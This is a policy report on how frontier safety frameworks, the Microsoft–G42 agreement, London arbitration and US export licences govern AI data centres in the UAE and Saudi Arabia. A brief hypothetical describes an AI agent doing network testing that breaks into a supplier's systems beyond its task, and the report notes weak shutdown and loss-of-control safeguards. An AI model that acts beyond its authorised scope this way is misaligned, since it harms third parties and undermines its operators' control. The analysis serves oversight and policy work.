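In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. The panel's evidence runs to 3 June 2026, later than SaferAI's. SaferAI found similar weaknesses with a different method, which makes the criticism more convincing than either set of grades alone.

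### Who can change the policies

Microsoft and G42 have not disclosed any clause that lets either company require the other to follow its framework. The closest known link is G42's adoption of Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, which the companies announced five months before either published its framework. If the IGAA covers later changes to those policies, it may now include Microsoft's framework. But G42 has since written its own framework with different thresholds, which suggests that it does not apply Microsoft's.

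G42 can apparently change its framework alone. Its governance board proposes changes and its Executive Leadership Committee approves them. The published procedure gives no role to Microsoft, to either government or to G42's board of directors, on which Brad Smith sits. At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews changes before the company adopts them. Microsoft promises to publish important changes within 30 days, so a partner that relied on public documents might learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

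Anthropic's policy shows how much can change this way. Until February 2026, when the company issued a new version, the policy committed it to pause training a sufficiently capable model if the required security was not yet in place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

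Anthropic's old policy had a stricter procedure for changes than G42's, because the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting a separate trust. The decision still stayed within the company's structure. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models from its data centres in the UAE, so the change affected the policy behind a service sold in the Gulf, and no Gulf partner is known to have had a say in it.

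Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since tests improve and some early thresholds turn out to be badly drawn. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell these revisions from weakened commitments without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. A contract could address this by specifying which version applies and requiring the partner's consent to any weakening. California law instead allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own framework, though G42 is probably not large enough for that law to apply.

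### Four cases with approved customers

The four cases below assume that every customer has passed the know-your-customer check. They leave aside unpublished contract clauses and licence conditions, which could add duties.

| Case | Known term or policy | Who must act | Who must be told | Must anyone stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a pathogen | The framework of the model's developer | The developer, mainly before release | G42: no known duty to tell outsiders. Microsoft: regulators and affected customers "as appropriate" after a serious incident | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate: G42 must restrict deployment, Microsoft must pause it |
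| A tenant trains a model past a capability threshold | The tenant's own framework, if it has one | The tenant | Authorities, if a law covers the tenant | Only if the tenant's framework or a law requires it |
| An AI agent attacks outside systems | Cyber thresholds before release; Microsoft's incident process afterwards | The developer | As in the first case | No explicit duty to switch the agent off |
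| Someone steals model weights | Security levels in the frameworks; cybersecurity terms in the IGAA | The developer and the data centre's operator | As in the first case | G42 must pause development if it can't restore the required security |

The laboratory worker with a clean record and a real Emirati address might ask Jais for help with a pathogen. If Jais is below the biological threshold, the framework requires no special protection, because G42 has concluded that the model can't help him much. G42 might still have trained the model to refuse because of the IGAA's red-teaming. If Jais is above the threshold, G42 would have to make it hard for even a determined user to get an answer.

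He is more likely to get useful help from a stronger American model. If he uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, neither G42's framework nor Microsoft's applies, because neither company developed the model. He would face OpenAI's safeguards and whatever monitoring Microsoft carries out under its product terms. If the model refuses his request, no known term in the Gulf deals requires anyone to warn the Emirati authorities about it.

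If a biotechnology firm rented 500 chips from G42 and trained a model that was good at designing toxins, G42's framework would not apply, because it covers G42's own models. G42 might notice a large training job, but it has no known duty to ask for test results or to cut off the firm based on those results. The IGAA's ban on training would not help either, because the firm isn't Chinese.

A larger tenant may have its own policy. If xAI trained a dangerous model at Humain's site, xAI's December 2025 policy would affect whether it could release the model. For weapons-related questions, xAI's test was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This tests the safeguards rather than the model's underlying capabilities, since a model could be capable of helping with weapons and still refuse. California also requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency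 Services regular summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally. California officials might therefore learn of a dangerous model in Riyadh before the Saudi government did.

Suppose an approved company uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network as well. Know-your-customer checks would not prevent this, because the customer is genuine and never asked for the attack. As far as outsiders know, the IGAA's cybersecurity terms are about protecting the partners' systems from intruders. An operator that limits outgoing traffic might block the agent, but no disclosed term requires such limits for this purpose.

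G42's cyber threshold would require safeguards on a model capable of powerful attacks, but G42 has no threshold for a model that acts without instructions. Microsoft does rate autonomy, and treats a model as high-risk if, for instance, it can do several days' worth of varied human work alone. In its framework, G42 promises to report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers. It does not explicitly promise to tell the supplier, which may be neither.

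xAI's policy is more direct about switching off a system, but leaves the choice to the company. If xAI decided that letting a system run would greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe, it "may" shut the system down temporarily. Across the industry, Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research plans for loss of control rather than working safeguards.

The Gulf terms fit the case of stolen model weights best, because the locked halls, staff checks and access logs of the Regulated Technology Environment all make theft harder. Responsibility is less clear when one company's model runs on another's machines. Anthropic's policy before February 2026 required the company to document how its most protected models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment. The equivalent terms for American models in the UAE are unknown.

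The frameworks do little once a model has been stolen. G42 designed its safeguards against misuse on the assumption that nobody has broken into its development systems. G42 can stop developing its next model, but that doesn't prevent the thief from running the stolen one. The most urgent step would be to warn governments and other developers, but neither framework sets a deadline for doing so.

### How security terms help indirectly

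Security terms can reduce catastrophic risk even if they don't mention it, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. As METR notes, measures against misuse, such as trained refusals and filters, are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure. The security controls in an Abu Dhabi data centre therefore help protect the other safeguards on the models stored there.

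Customer checks can also help by keeping some hostile groups away from the chips needed to train a large model. If an approved customer misuses a model, investigators can start from a name and a payment record, and the operator can close the account.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Microsoft's measures for high-risk models should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, but Washington's main worry in the Gulf is a foreign intelligence service. For critical-risk models, Microsoft writes that "further work and investment are needed" before security practices are good enough. G42's goals are more ambitious. Even its second level is meant to make theft by state-sponsored hackers highly unlikely, but G42 has not published test results showing whether it meets that goal.

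Security terms also do not help with a model whose weights anyone can download. G42 allows open release at its lowest security level. If its tests missed a dangerous ability in such a model, users could run the model on their own machines, and G42 could not take it back.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without the terms. Microsoft's controls probably made it easier for American officials to approve chips for the UAE. If the UAE would otherwise have had no advanced cluster, the deals added chips, users to supervise and another place from which weights could be stolen. If it would otherwise have had a similar cluster built with Huawei equipment and no American oversight, the terms probably made the world safer. A Huawei cluster looks less likely than defenders of the deals suggest, given G42's 2023 understanding with the Commerce Department, though G42 might have gone back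 to Chinese suppliers if the American chips had never come.

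## What Microsoft or another partner could enforce in arbitration

Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024, in an interview that Free Malaysia Today carried, that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It said it would not have to rely on the UAE's legal system and could seize assets in many countries if G42 broke the agreement. Neither company has published the size of the penalties, the breaches that trigger them or the law that governs the contract.

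In arbitration, the parties take a dispute to private judges whom they help to choose, and agree in advance to accept the result. English courts supervise the procedure because the parties chose London, but the law of New York or Abu Dhabi could still govern the contract itself. Companies often combine London arbitration with English law, so English law is a reasonable guess for the IGAA. Several obstacles to a claim depend on whether that guess is right.

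The partners in the main Humain deals and in Stargate UAE have not announced a comparable remedy. If their contracts contain arbitration clauses, as large international contracts usually do, the partners would face many of the same obstacles.

### From discovery to seizure

Suppose the film studio in Cyprus, which secretly works for a supplier to China's military, rents Microsoft's cloud services through G42. Microsoft would first have to find out who is behind the studio. Because G42 dealt with the customer, Microsoft would depend on its own reported right to audit, the companies' weekly reviews or a tip. If American intelligence officers supplied the tip, they might not let Microsoft show their evidence to the arbitrators.

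Microsoft would then send G42 a written notice of the breach. Many commercial contracts give the other side time to fix a breach. If the IGAA does too, G42 could close the studio's account and perhaps owe nothing, even if the studio had already finished training its model. The joint compliance committee would be an obvious place to settle the matter quietly.

If the companies could not settle, Microsoft would start the arbitration. Usually each side names one arbitrator, and those two or an arbitration institution choose a third. The parties exchange documents and call witnesses, and a large case often takes more than a year. The studio might need only two months to train its model, so any decision on the penalty would probably come long after training ended. Many arbitration rules let a party ask for an urgent order, and an order to cut off the studio would do more for security than a penalty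 paid later.

The arbitrators' final decision, or award, binds both companies. English courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as serious unfairness in the procedure or a lack of jurisdiction, and sometimes for an error of law. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft would ask the courts of a country where G42 has property to recognise the award. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, the United States, France and Italy, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty that obliges their courts to recognise foreign awards without retrying the case. A court may refuse for a few reasons, such as the losing company having had no chance to present its case, or enforcement violating the country's public policy.

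A court, not Microsoft, would freeze a bank account or order a sale, and only up to the amount that G42 owed. G42 has a growing number of assets abroad. It recently announced data centres in France and Italy and set up a company for Europe and the UK, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*. But if a subsidiary owns the machines in France, Microsoft could normally take only G42's shares in that subsidiary, unless the subsidiary had also signed the contract. A buyer of seized chips might also need American permission to move them. Much of G42's property is presumably in the UAE, and Microsoft would need the Emirati courts to reach it.

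### Penalties that are too large

English courts do not enforce every sum that the parties to a contract have agreed. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Makdessi sold Cavendish a controlling stake in the holding company of the largest advertising and marketing group in the Middle East and promised not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he lost the last two instalments of the price under the contract, and Cavendish could make him sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. He argued that these terms were unenforceable penalties.

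Makdessi lost to Cavendish. The court held that a term is a penalty if it imposes a burden on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance. Cavendish had a legitimate interest in Makdessi's loyalty because the goodwill of the business depended on it.

This test matters a lot for Microsoft because its direct loss from the Cypriot studio might be close to zero. The studio paid its bills, and Microsoft may even have made a profit. If arbitrators found the agreed sum to be a penalty, they could not reduce it to a fair amount. The whole clause would be unenforceable, as the UK Supreme Court explained, and Microsoft could claim only ordinary damages for its own loss, not for harm to anyone else. So if Microsoft negotiated a very large sum to deter G42, it may have ended up with less protection than a moderate sum would have given it.

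Microsoft could defend the clause by citing a 1915 case about Dunlop, the tyre maker, which the Supreme Court discussed with approval. A dealer had to pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Dunlop lost nothing directly when a dealer undercut that price, but undercutting could have disrupted its whole dealer network, and the judges upheld the charge. Similarly, Microsoft could lose the trust of American officials, on whom its exports to the UAE depend, over a single barred customer.

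The argument seems strong, especially for a contract between two well-advised companies. When such parties have comparable bargaining power, the court starts from the view that "the parties themselves are the best judges of what is legitimate", as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015). G42 could answer that it lacked comparable bargaining power in 2024, when it had hardly any other way to get advanced chips.

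Arbitrators would be more likely to treat the clause as a penalty if G42 owed the same sum for a late audit report as for allowing a Chinese military user, though the court in Dunlop upheld a flat £5 despite that objection. They would judge the clause as of the time the companies agreed to it, so a disastrous breach in 2027 would not justify an excessive sum.

Microsoft could also avoid the rule by, for example, charging G42 less for cloud services in every quarter in which an audit finds no barred user. Losing that discount would be part of the price and need not be a punishment for a breach. The Supreme Court treated Makdessi's lost instalments similarly, but it also warned that judges look at what a term does, whatever the parties call it.

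Choosing another law would probably not remove the problem altogether, because all other developed legal systems have a similar rule, according to the court.

### Promises that are hard to break

Microsoft can claim a penalty only if it proves a breach, and some of the promises are too vague for it to do so. Microsoft announced the IGAA as a binding agreement to "apply world-class best practices" for secure, trusted and responsible AI. English judges and arbitrators would probably not reject this promise as meaningless, because they try to give commercial terms a meaning, particularly when both sides have already acted on them. But they would have to ask experts what the best practices were.

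That standard might be quite low, given the poor scores SaferAI gave companies' frontier safety frameworks. If Microsoft complained that G42's safeguards were poor, G42 could reply that its framework had scored better than most, including Microsoft's own.

The red-teaming policy is easier to enforce, if the IGAA includes it. If G42 released a new version of Jais without any red-teaming, the missing test records would prove the breach. If G42 tested the model but missed a prompt that produced advice on a pathogen, Microsoft would have to show that the policy required a better test. Basing a claim on G42's frontier safety framework would be harder still, since the framework is not known to be part of the contract.

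The ban on training by Chinese firms looks like the strongest ground for a claim. Whether a company trained a model is mostly a question of fact, which the machines' records can help to answer. The parties would argue about definitions, such as whether a Dubai subsidiary of a Shenzhen developer counts as Chinese, and about what G42 could reasonably have discovered. Microsoft can therefore most easily enforce promises about who uses the chips. Promises about how models behave, which matter more for several catastrophic risks, would be the hardest to bring before a tribunal.

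### State links and state property

Governments are normally immune from each other's courts, but in England a company with close ties to a ruling family mostly does not share that protection. Under the UK's *State Immunity Act 1978*, a body that is distinct from the government's executive organs and can sue or be sued is immune only for acts "in the exercise of sovereign authority". Renting out computing power is a commercial activity, so G42 could hardly claim immunity for it.

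G42 would have a stronger claim to immunity if the Emirati security services had ordered it to give someone access to the machines. Even then, its agreement to arbitrate would probably defeat the claim. A state that agrees in writing to arbitrate loses its immunity in English court proceedings about that arbitration, unless the agreement provides otherwise, and a separate company is immune only where the state would have been.

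The rules on seizure are stricter when the property belongs to a state. A state that consents to be sued does not thereby consent to let creditors take its property. Unless it also consents to that in writing, creditors can take only property that it uses, or intends to use, for commercial purposes. Suppose G42 ran a data centre near London in which an Emirati ministry owned some of the servers. If the UAE's ambassador certified that the ministry's servers had no commercial use, an English court would accept the certificate unless Microsoft proved the opposite. G42's own servers in the same data centre would normally have no such protection.

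Immunity could be a bigger obstacle for xAI, which has a framework agreement with the Saudi state as well as with Humain. If that agreement has an arbitration clause and the kingdom broke a promise, xAI could probably win an award. To collect on it in England, xAI would still have to find state property used for commercial purposes. The State Immunity Act also prevents English courts from ordering the kingdom to act, for example to switch off a cluster, unless it has consented in writing. Other countries have their own immunity rules, so the outcome could be different in Paris or New York.

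### What outsiders can learn and do

Arbitration hearings are private, and English law generally obliges the parties to keep the documents and the award confidential. The arbitrators could find that a Chinese military supplier had trained a model in Abu Dhabi without the public learning of it. Whether the US Commerce Department found out would depend on the contract, the conditions attached to Microsoft's licences and the companies' willingness to disclose it. The finding might become public if Microsoft had to go to court to collect an award, since courts often publish their judgments. But a company may be more willing to pursue a partner if it can do so without revealing security weaknesses in public.

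The explanatory notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* recall that for a long time only the parties to an English contract could sue on it, even if they had made it for somebody else's benefit. The Act relaxed this rule by letting an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. In either case, the contract has to identify the outsider by name or as a member of a group.

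The US government would be the most plausible outsider to use this Act, because Microsoft and G42 say that the agreement gives assurances to the two governments. If a clause named the Commerce Department as the beneficiary of the customer checks, the department might be able to bring its own claim against G42, though it would have to use the same London arbitration. Once the department had told G42 that it accepted the term, or G42 knew that the department had relied on it, the companies normally could not remove the department's right without its consent. That would fix one of the main weaknesses of company terms, that the companies can soften them in private.

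The IGAA probably does not let outsiders enforce it. Companies can exclude the Act when they draft a contract, as LexisNexis' *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* notes, and commercial lawyers routinely do so. The victims of an attack would have a much weaker claim than the Commerce Department, since a contract about cloud services is unlikely to identify them as people it is meant to benefit. Companies can choose to give outsiders a right to arbitrate, as clothing brands have done for trade unions, but neither Microsoft nor G42 has mentioned such a right.

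### Whether Microsoft would want to sue

Unless the contract gives rights to others, Microsoft alone decides whether to claim a penalty. Microsoft also owns shares in G42 and supplies its cloud services, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board. As a director, Smith would normally owe duties to G42, and he would probably have to leave the room while the board discussed a claim by Microsoft.

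Microsoft also planned to be G42's customer. According to AJOT's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China*, Microsoft intended to host some of its own applications in G42's data centres and to use the relationship to reach customers in Africa and Central Asia. G42's chief executive declined to say how much G42 would spend on Microsoft's cloud, so outsiders can't work out how much business Microsoft would risk by suing.

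If a partner cares only about money, it sues when:

chance of winning × penalty > legal costs + lost business

The table applies this rule to four cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Chance of winning × penalty | Legal costs + lost business | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valuable partner breaks the contract | 60% × $100 million = $60 million | $10 million + $80 million = $90 million | Does not sue |
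| A less valuable partner does the same | 60% × $100 million = $60 million | $10 million + $30 million = $40 million | Sues |
| The valuable partner faces twice the penalty | 60% × $200 million = $120 million | $10 million + $80 million = $90 million | Sues |
| The penalty is invalid, which leaves $1 million in damages | 60% × $1 million = $0.6 million | $10 million + $80 million = $90 million | Does not sue |

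A claim against the valuable partner is financially worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $150 million. Owning shares in the partner raises that threshold. If Microsoft owned 10% of G42 (also an invented number), a $100 million penalty would lower the value of its shares by about $10 million, and its expected gain would fall from $60 million to $54 million.

Microsoft's calculation of whether to sue leaves out harm to the public. It would compare $60 million with $90 million whether the barred user had scheduled lorries or planned a cyberattack that caused $10 billion in damage. A larger penalty would make Microsoft more willing to sue, but under English law the penalty must be proportionate to Microsoft's legitimate interest. The $10 billion would count only to the extent that it affected that interest.

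Microsoft does threaten partners when its own revenue is at stake. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI deal* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Microsoft was considering legal action over the deal in March 2026. OpenAI had promised to route access to its models through Azure, and Microsoft's executives thought the deal would violate this promise. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it."

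A source familiar with OpenAI's position doubted that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon-OpenAI deal, because a lawsuit would bring scrutiny while regulators were investigating Microsoft's cloud business (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, 2026). Private arbitration against G42 would bring less scrutiny, but Microsoft would also have less financial reason to pursue it. OpenAI's alleged breach would have moved paying customers to a rival, whereas a barred user on Microsoft's cloud brings in revenue until someone removes it.

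Other partners would have to weigh similar gains and losses. Nvidia would risk losing Humain's next order if it brought a claim over a missing customer check, and no announced term entitles it to a penalty that could make up for the loss. A tenant such as Luma would have a stronger motive to bring a claim if Humain's staff copied its model weights, because Luma itself would bear the loss.

### Pressure without a tribunal

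The sum leaves out what Microsoft could lose by doing nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring the valuable partner's breach carried a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in business because customers or officials no longer trusted Microsoft. That adds $50 million to the expected benefit of acting, more than the $36 million gap between $54 million and $90 million. The risk to its reputation can therefore give Microsoft enough reason to act, but only if someone outside the two companies is likely to find out, and the 5% shrinks as the arrangement becomes more confidential.

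Fear of losing licences works the same way and may be stronger, since the US government can cut off the chips. But it is hard for G42 to know what conduct would protect its access. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they did not know whether to take seriously the condition that G42 become a US company to keep its licence-free access. G42 has good reason to avoid a scandal before the April 2027 deadline, but less reason to think that careful customer checks alone would be enough to keep that access.

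Microsoft's most useful remedy is probably suspending service. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, leaving the customer to complain afterward. In the film studio's case, Microsoft could block only the studio's account, which would stop the training with little harm to Microsoft's own business. It could also threaten to suspend G42 itself, which agreed in 2024 to move its essential systems to Azure.

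The larger threat, a general suspension, is less believable. It could disrupt hospitals and the work of Abu Dhabi's government, which has Microsoft's Copilot on tens of thousands of computers. The Emirati state would be unlikely to treat that as a private dispute. Microsoft also has more to lose in the region than it did in 2024, because it has since announced a technology framework for four Gulf states, as Combs reported.

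Microsoft would also need a contractual right to suspend its services. English law generally does not let a party stop performing just because the other side has broken a term, although cloud contracts usually include a clause that allows it. If Microsoft suspended services without such a clause, it could face a claim in the London arbitration. Suspension also affects only what Microsoft supplies. If G42 bought a cluster from Nvidia and ran it without Microsoft's software, Microsoft could not shut it down. Microsoft could threaten to withdraw other services, but G42 could weigh that threat against the value of the customer using the cluster.

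### No known dispute

There is no known arbitration between Microsoft and G42 over the IGAA, and no known penalty. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because G42 has kept its promises, the weekly reviews have caught problems early, Microsoft has overlooked breaches, or the companies have settled a dispute in confidence.

The partnership's best-known setback was a disagreement over payment with Kenya's government, in which Microsoft and G42 were on the same side. The companies asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity each year at their planned $1 billion data centre. The talks broke down when Kenya could not give the guarantees Microsoft wanted, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s African data centre falters on payment demands, Bloomberg News reports*, though a Kenyan official said the project had not failed.

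## What the US government can enforce through export licences

Microsoft owes compliance with an export licence to the US Commerce Department, so it cannot overlook a breach of the licence as it could a breach of its contract with G42. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants the licences, writes their conditions and penalises companies that break them.

### How a company promise gains public force

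A licence can repeat a promise that companies have already made to each other. Microsoft executives said in May 2024 that the IGAA barred Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology. That September, BIS gave Microsoft a licence with a very similar ban, according to Axios' *Scoop* (December 2024), which relied on unnamed sources. G42's promise to Microsoft was still private, but the licence gave Microsoft a stronger reason to enforce it, because a mistake by G42 could put the licence at risk.

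BIS can also base a licence on a company's promise without writing that promise into the licence. Microsoft said it received its early licences largely because of the work it had done to meet their security conditions. If BIS approves an export because it trusts a company's security and customer checks, it can refuse the next one if they get worse. It could not fine the company for that decline unless the company had broken a licence condition or misled BIS in its application.

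Licences also give companies a reason to report their own mistakes, because BIS usually reduces the penalty for those that do. If Microsoft found that the Cypriot film studio was working for a Chinese military supplier, it might tell BIS about a breach that it could otherwise have settled privately with G42.

### Approvals and delays since 2024

The 2024 licence covered a data centre in the UAE that Microsoft runs itself. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List. According to Axios, the limits covered the Chinese government, employees of any organisation headquartered in China, and people physically in China. They presumably covered remote access too, since they applied to people who were not in the UAE. The training ban applied to people from all the embargoed countries.

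Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which would bring the total to nearly four times the earlier level. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) described this as more than 60,000 chips, but the actual number was probably much smaller, because Microsoft was shipping GB300s, which are far more powerful. Microsoft said the new licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which it did not publish.

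In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Even if a GB300 were equivalent to only five A100s, each company could buy the equivalent of 175,000 A100s, almost three times Microsoft's September allowance. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them at the time, so the details may not have been final.

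The table lists the main decisions found up to December 2026.

| Date | Decision | Quantity | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE | Undisclosed; Microsoft's licences under Biden came to 21,500 A100-equivalents | No access for people from embargoed countries or on US blacklists; no model training for embargoed countries |
| September 2025 | Further licences for Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Stricter safeguards, unpublished |
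| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each | Security and reporting, unpublished |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved recipients in the UAE | No limit set | General end-use controls still apply; approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| November 2026 | Worldwide rule on remote access | Applies above the power of about 750 Nvidia H100s | Licence needed to supply that much computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries |

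No refusal of a licence to Microsoft, G42 or Humain is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that BIS never refused one, because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Delays are easier to see. Officials' worries about China delayed the 2024 approval. After Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Microsoft waited until September for approval, and Brad Smith told Semafor that the company had almost run out of computing power in the UAE. Such a delay can hurt a company even if BIS doesn't accuse it of anything.

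The July 2026 rule put G42 in a better position than Humain. G42 is exempt from licence requirements for now, while Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted. The exemption also covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general. Eight American companies received it: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

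The exemption may have made it harder for the US government to enforce G42's promises. The November 2025 approval came with security and reporting conditions, but the July rule lists no equivalent conditions for chips that G42 buys without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) advised exporters with open licences to check whether they could move shipments to a licence exception. Conditions on chips that G42 received under a licence would normally still apply, so G42 could have different duties for two identical racks in the same hall. G42 may have agreed separately to treat all its chips the same way.

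### What BIS can do about a breach

The US government's strongest threat against a company that wants to grow is probably to refuse its next licence. BIS can turn down an application on national security grounds without proving that anyone broke a rule. Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, and its November 2025 approval covers less than 9% of that.

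The maximum penalties in the table come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the civil figure includes the January 2025 inflation adjustment.

| Remedy | Legal limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next licence | None fixed | Works only while the company wants more chips |
| Suspend or revoke a licence | BIS can act without notice | Does not bring back chips that have arrived |
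| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | BIS has to discover and prove the violation |
| Criminal prosecution | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful |
| Entity List or a ban on receiving American goods | Can cover everything under US export controls | Also hurts American suppliers and relations with the Gulf state |

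The maximum civil fine can be much larger for an illegal shipment than for illegally renting out computing time. If someone diverted servers worth $400 million, the maximum would be $800 million. If a data centre illegally rented out $2 million of computing time and BIS treated the rental as the transaction, the maximum would be $4 million. BIS does not usually have to prove intent to impose a civil fine, so civil fines are easier to use than prosecution.

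G42's exemption gives BIS a different kind of threat, because BIS can let it expire. In its explanation of the July rule, Commerce told G42 and Core42 to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for renewed approval. The binding text in the Federal Register provides only that their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention becoming US companies. BIS could therefore extend the approval of an Emirati G42, or let it lapse while G42 is still negotiating with American investors.

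If G42 had to apply again, the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security assistant. BIS will judge UAE companies that want other sensitive goods partly on their compliance record, and it would presumably look at G42's record too. This gives G42 a reason to comply, but the decision also depends on foreign policy.

### Who is liable

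The exporter normally holds the licence and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those directed at another party. When Microsoft sends chips to its own data centre, the exporter and the operator belong to the same American group. BIS can fine the company in the United States and refuse its other licence applications, so Microsoft has good reason to be careful even when a Gulf partner would prefer looser checks.

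The November 2025 approvals are more complicated because G42 and Humain themselves had to meet the security and reporting requirements, although an American supplier would usually ship the chips. BIS could hold Humain responsible for failing to send a report, while the supplier would be liable for shipping more chips than BIS had allowed. Both could be liable if Humain was about to pass chips to a barred user and the supplier knew.

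American export law applies to foreign companies that handle controlled chips, but collecting a fine from one may be difficult. EnterpriseAM quotes G42 as saying it has US-based entities, which might give the authorities some property to pursue. Prosecutors could charge a G42 or Humain executive, but the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably rely more on cutting off supplies than on American court cases.

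### After the chips arrive

US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States. Its owner may need permission to send it to another country or pass it to another company in the same country. BIS can't switch off a chip in Riyadh or send agents to take it, but if someone breaks the rules, other companies that know about the violation generally may not service, finance or buy the chip. A data centre could keep running illegally obtained chips for a while, but it would have trouble getting repairs from the manufacturer.

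On 19 November 2026, a new rule partly closed the remote-access gap in these controls. A licence is now required if a party knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

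The duty also applies to later changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi bought its chips for local hospitals and then wanted to offer a large block of them to a developer from Shenzhen. It would first need permission from BIS, even though the chips were already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The supplier must warn the data centre of this duty when shipping new chips.

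G42's exemption probably does not free it from BIS's remote-access rule, because the July rule left the general controls on end uses and end users in place, and the remote-access rule is one of them. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence for its own approved business, but would still need one to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

The rule also requires a supplier to investigate the data centre and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives Nvidia a legal reason to ask Humain who rents its machines, even though asking could lose Nvidia the next order.

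If the film studio in Cyprus rented 2,000 H100s to train a model for the Chinese military supplier, the rule would apply, because it covers training that benefits such a company even when an intermediary rents the chips. Renting 700 would fall below the threshold, although 700 H100s could do as much computing in roughly five and a half months as DeepSeek needed to train V3. The studio could also hide its client, and a data centre that checked honestly but poorly might not know enough to be liable.

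Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), some of BIS's claims about the legality of older arrangements are open to challenge. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the threshold.

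### What BIS can see

Outsiders know about the 2024 access limits only because people familiar with the licence spoke to a reporter, and they know even less about the later licences. If a licence required Humain to report every customer above a certain size, for example, a journalist who discovered an unreported one would not know that Humain had broken a condition.

BIS has shown with China that it can publish at least some terms. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for certain chip exports to China. The recipient has to check its customers and block remote access by unauthorised parties, and shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker sells for use in the United States. Commerce could publish similar general conditions for the Gulf without revealing prices or the layout of a data centre. It may still be sensible to keep some security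 details secret, such as how often guards count the chips, because they could help a thief.

BIS promised in November 2025 to monitor G42 and Humain "on an ongoing basis". Neither that announcement nor the July rule gives a number of inspectors or a schedule of visits. BIS's export control officer in the UAE deals with far more than AI chips, because smugglers move many kinds of American goods through the country, which is a large trading hub. The whole bureau had about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to control exports to every country. It therefore has to rely heavily on companies' own reports, including those from G42's Regulated Technology Environment.

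BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, which could free a little time for inspections. But officials can use an application to ask for documents and demand changes before a chip leaves the country. BIS has lost many of those opportunities with approved UAE recipients and would more often have to find problems after export.

### Conditions that change with policy

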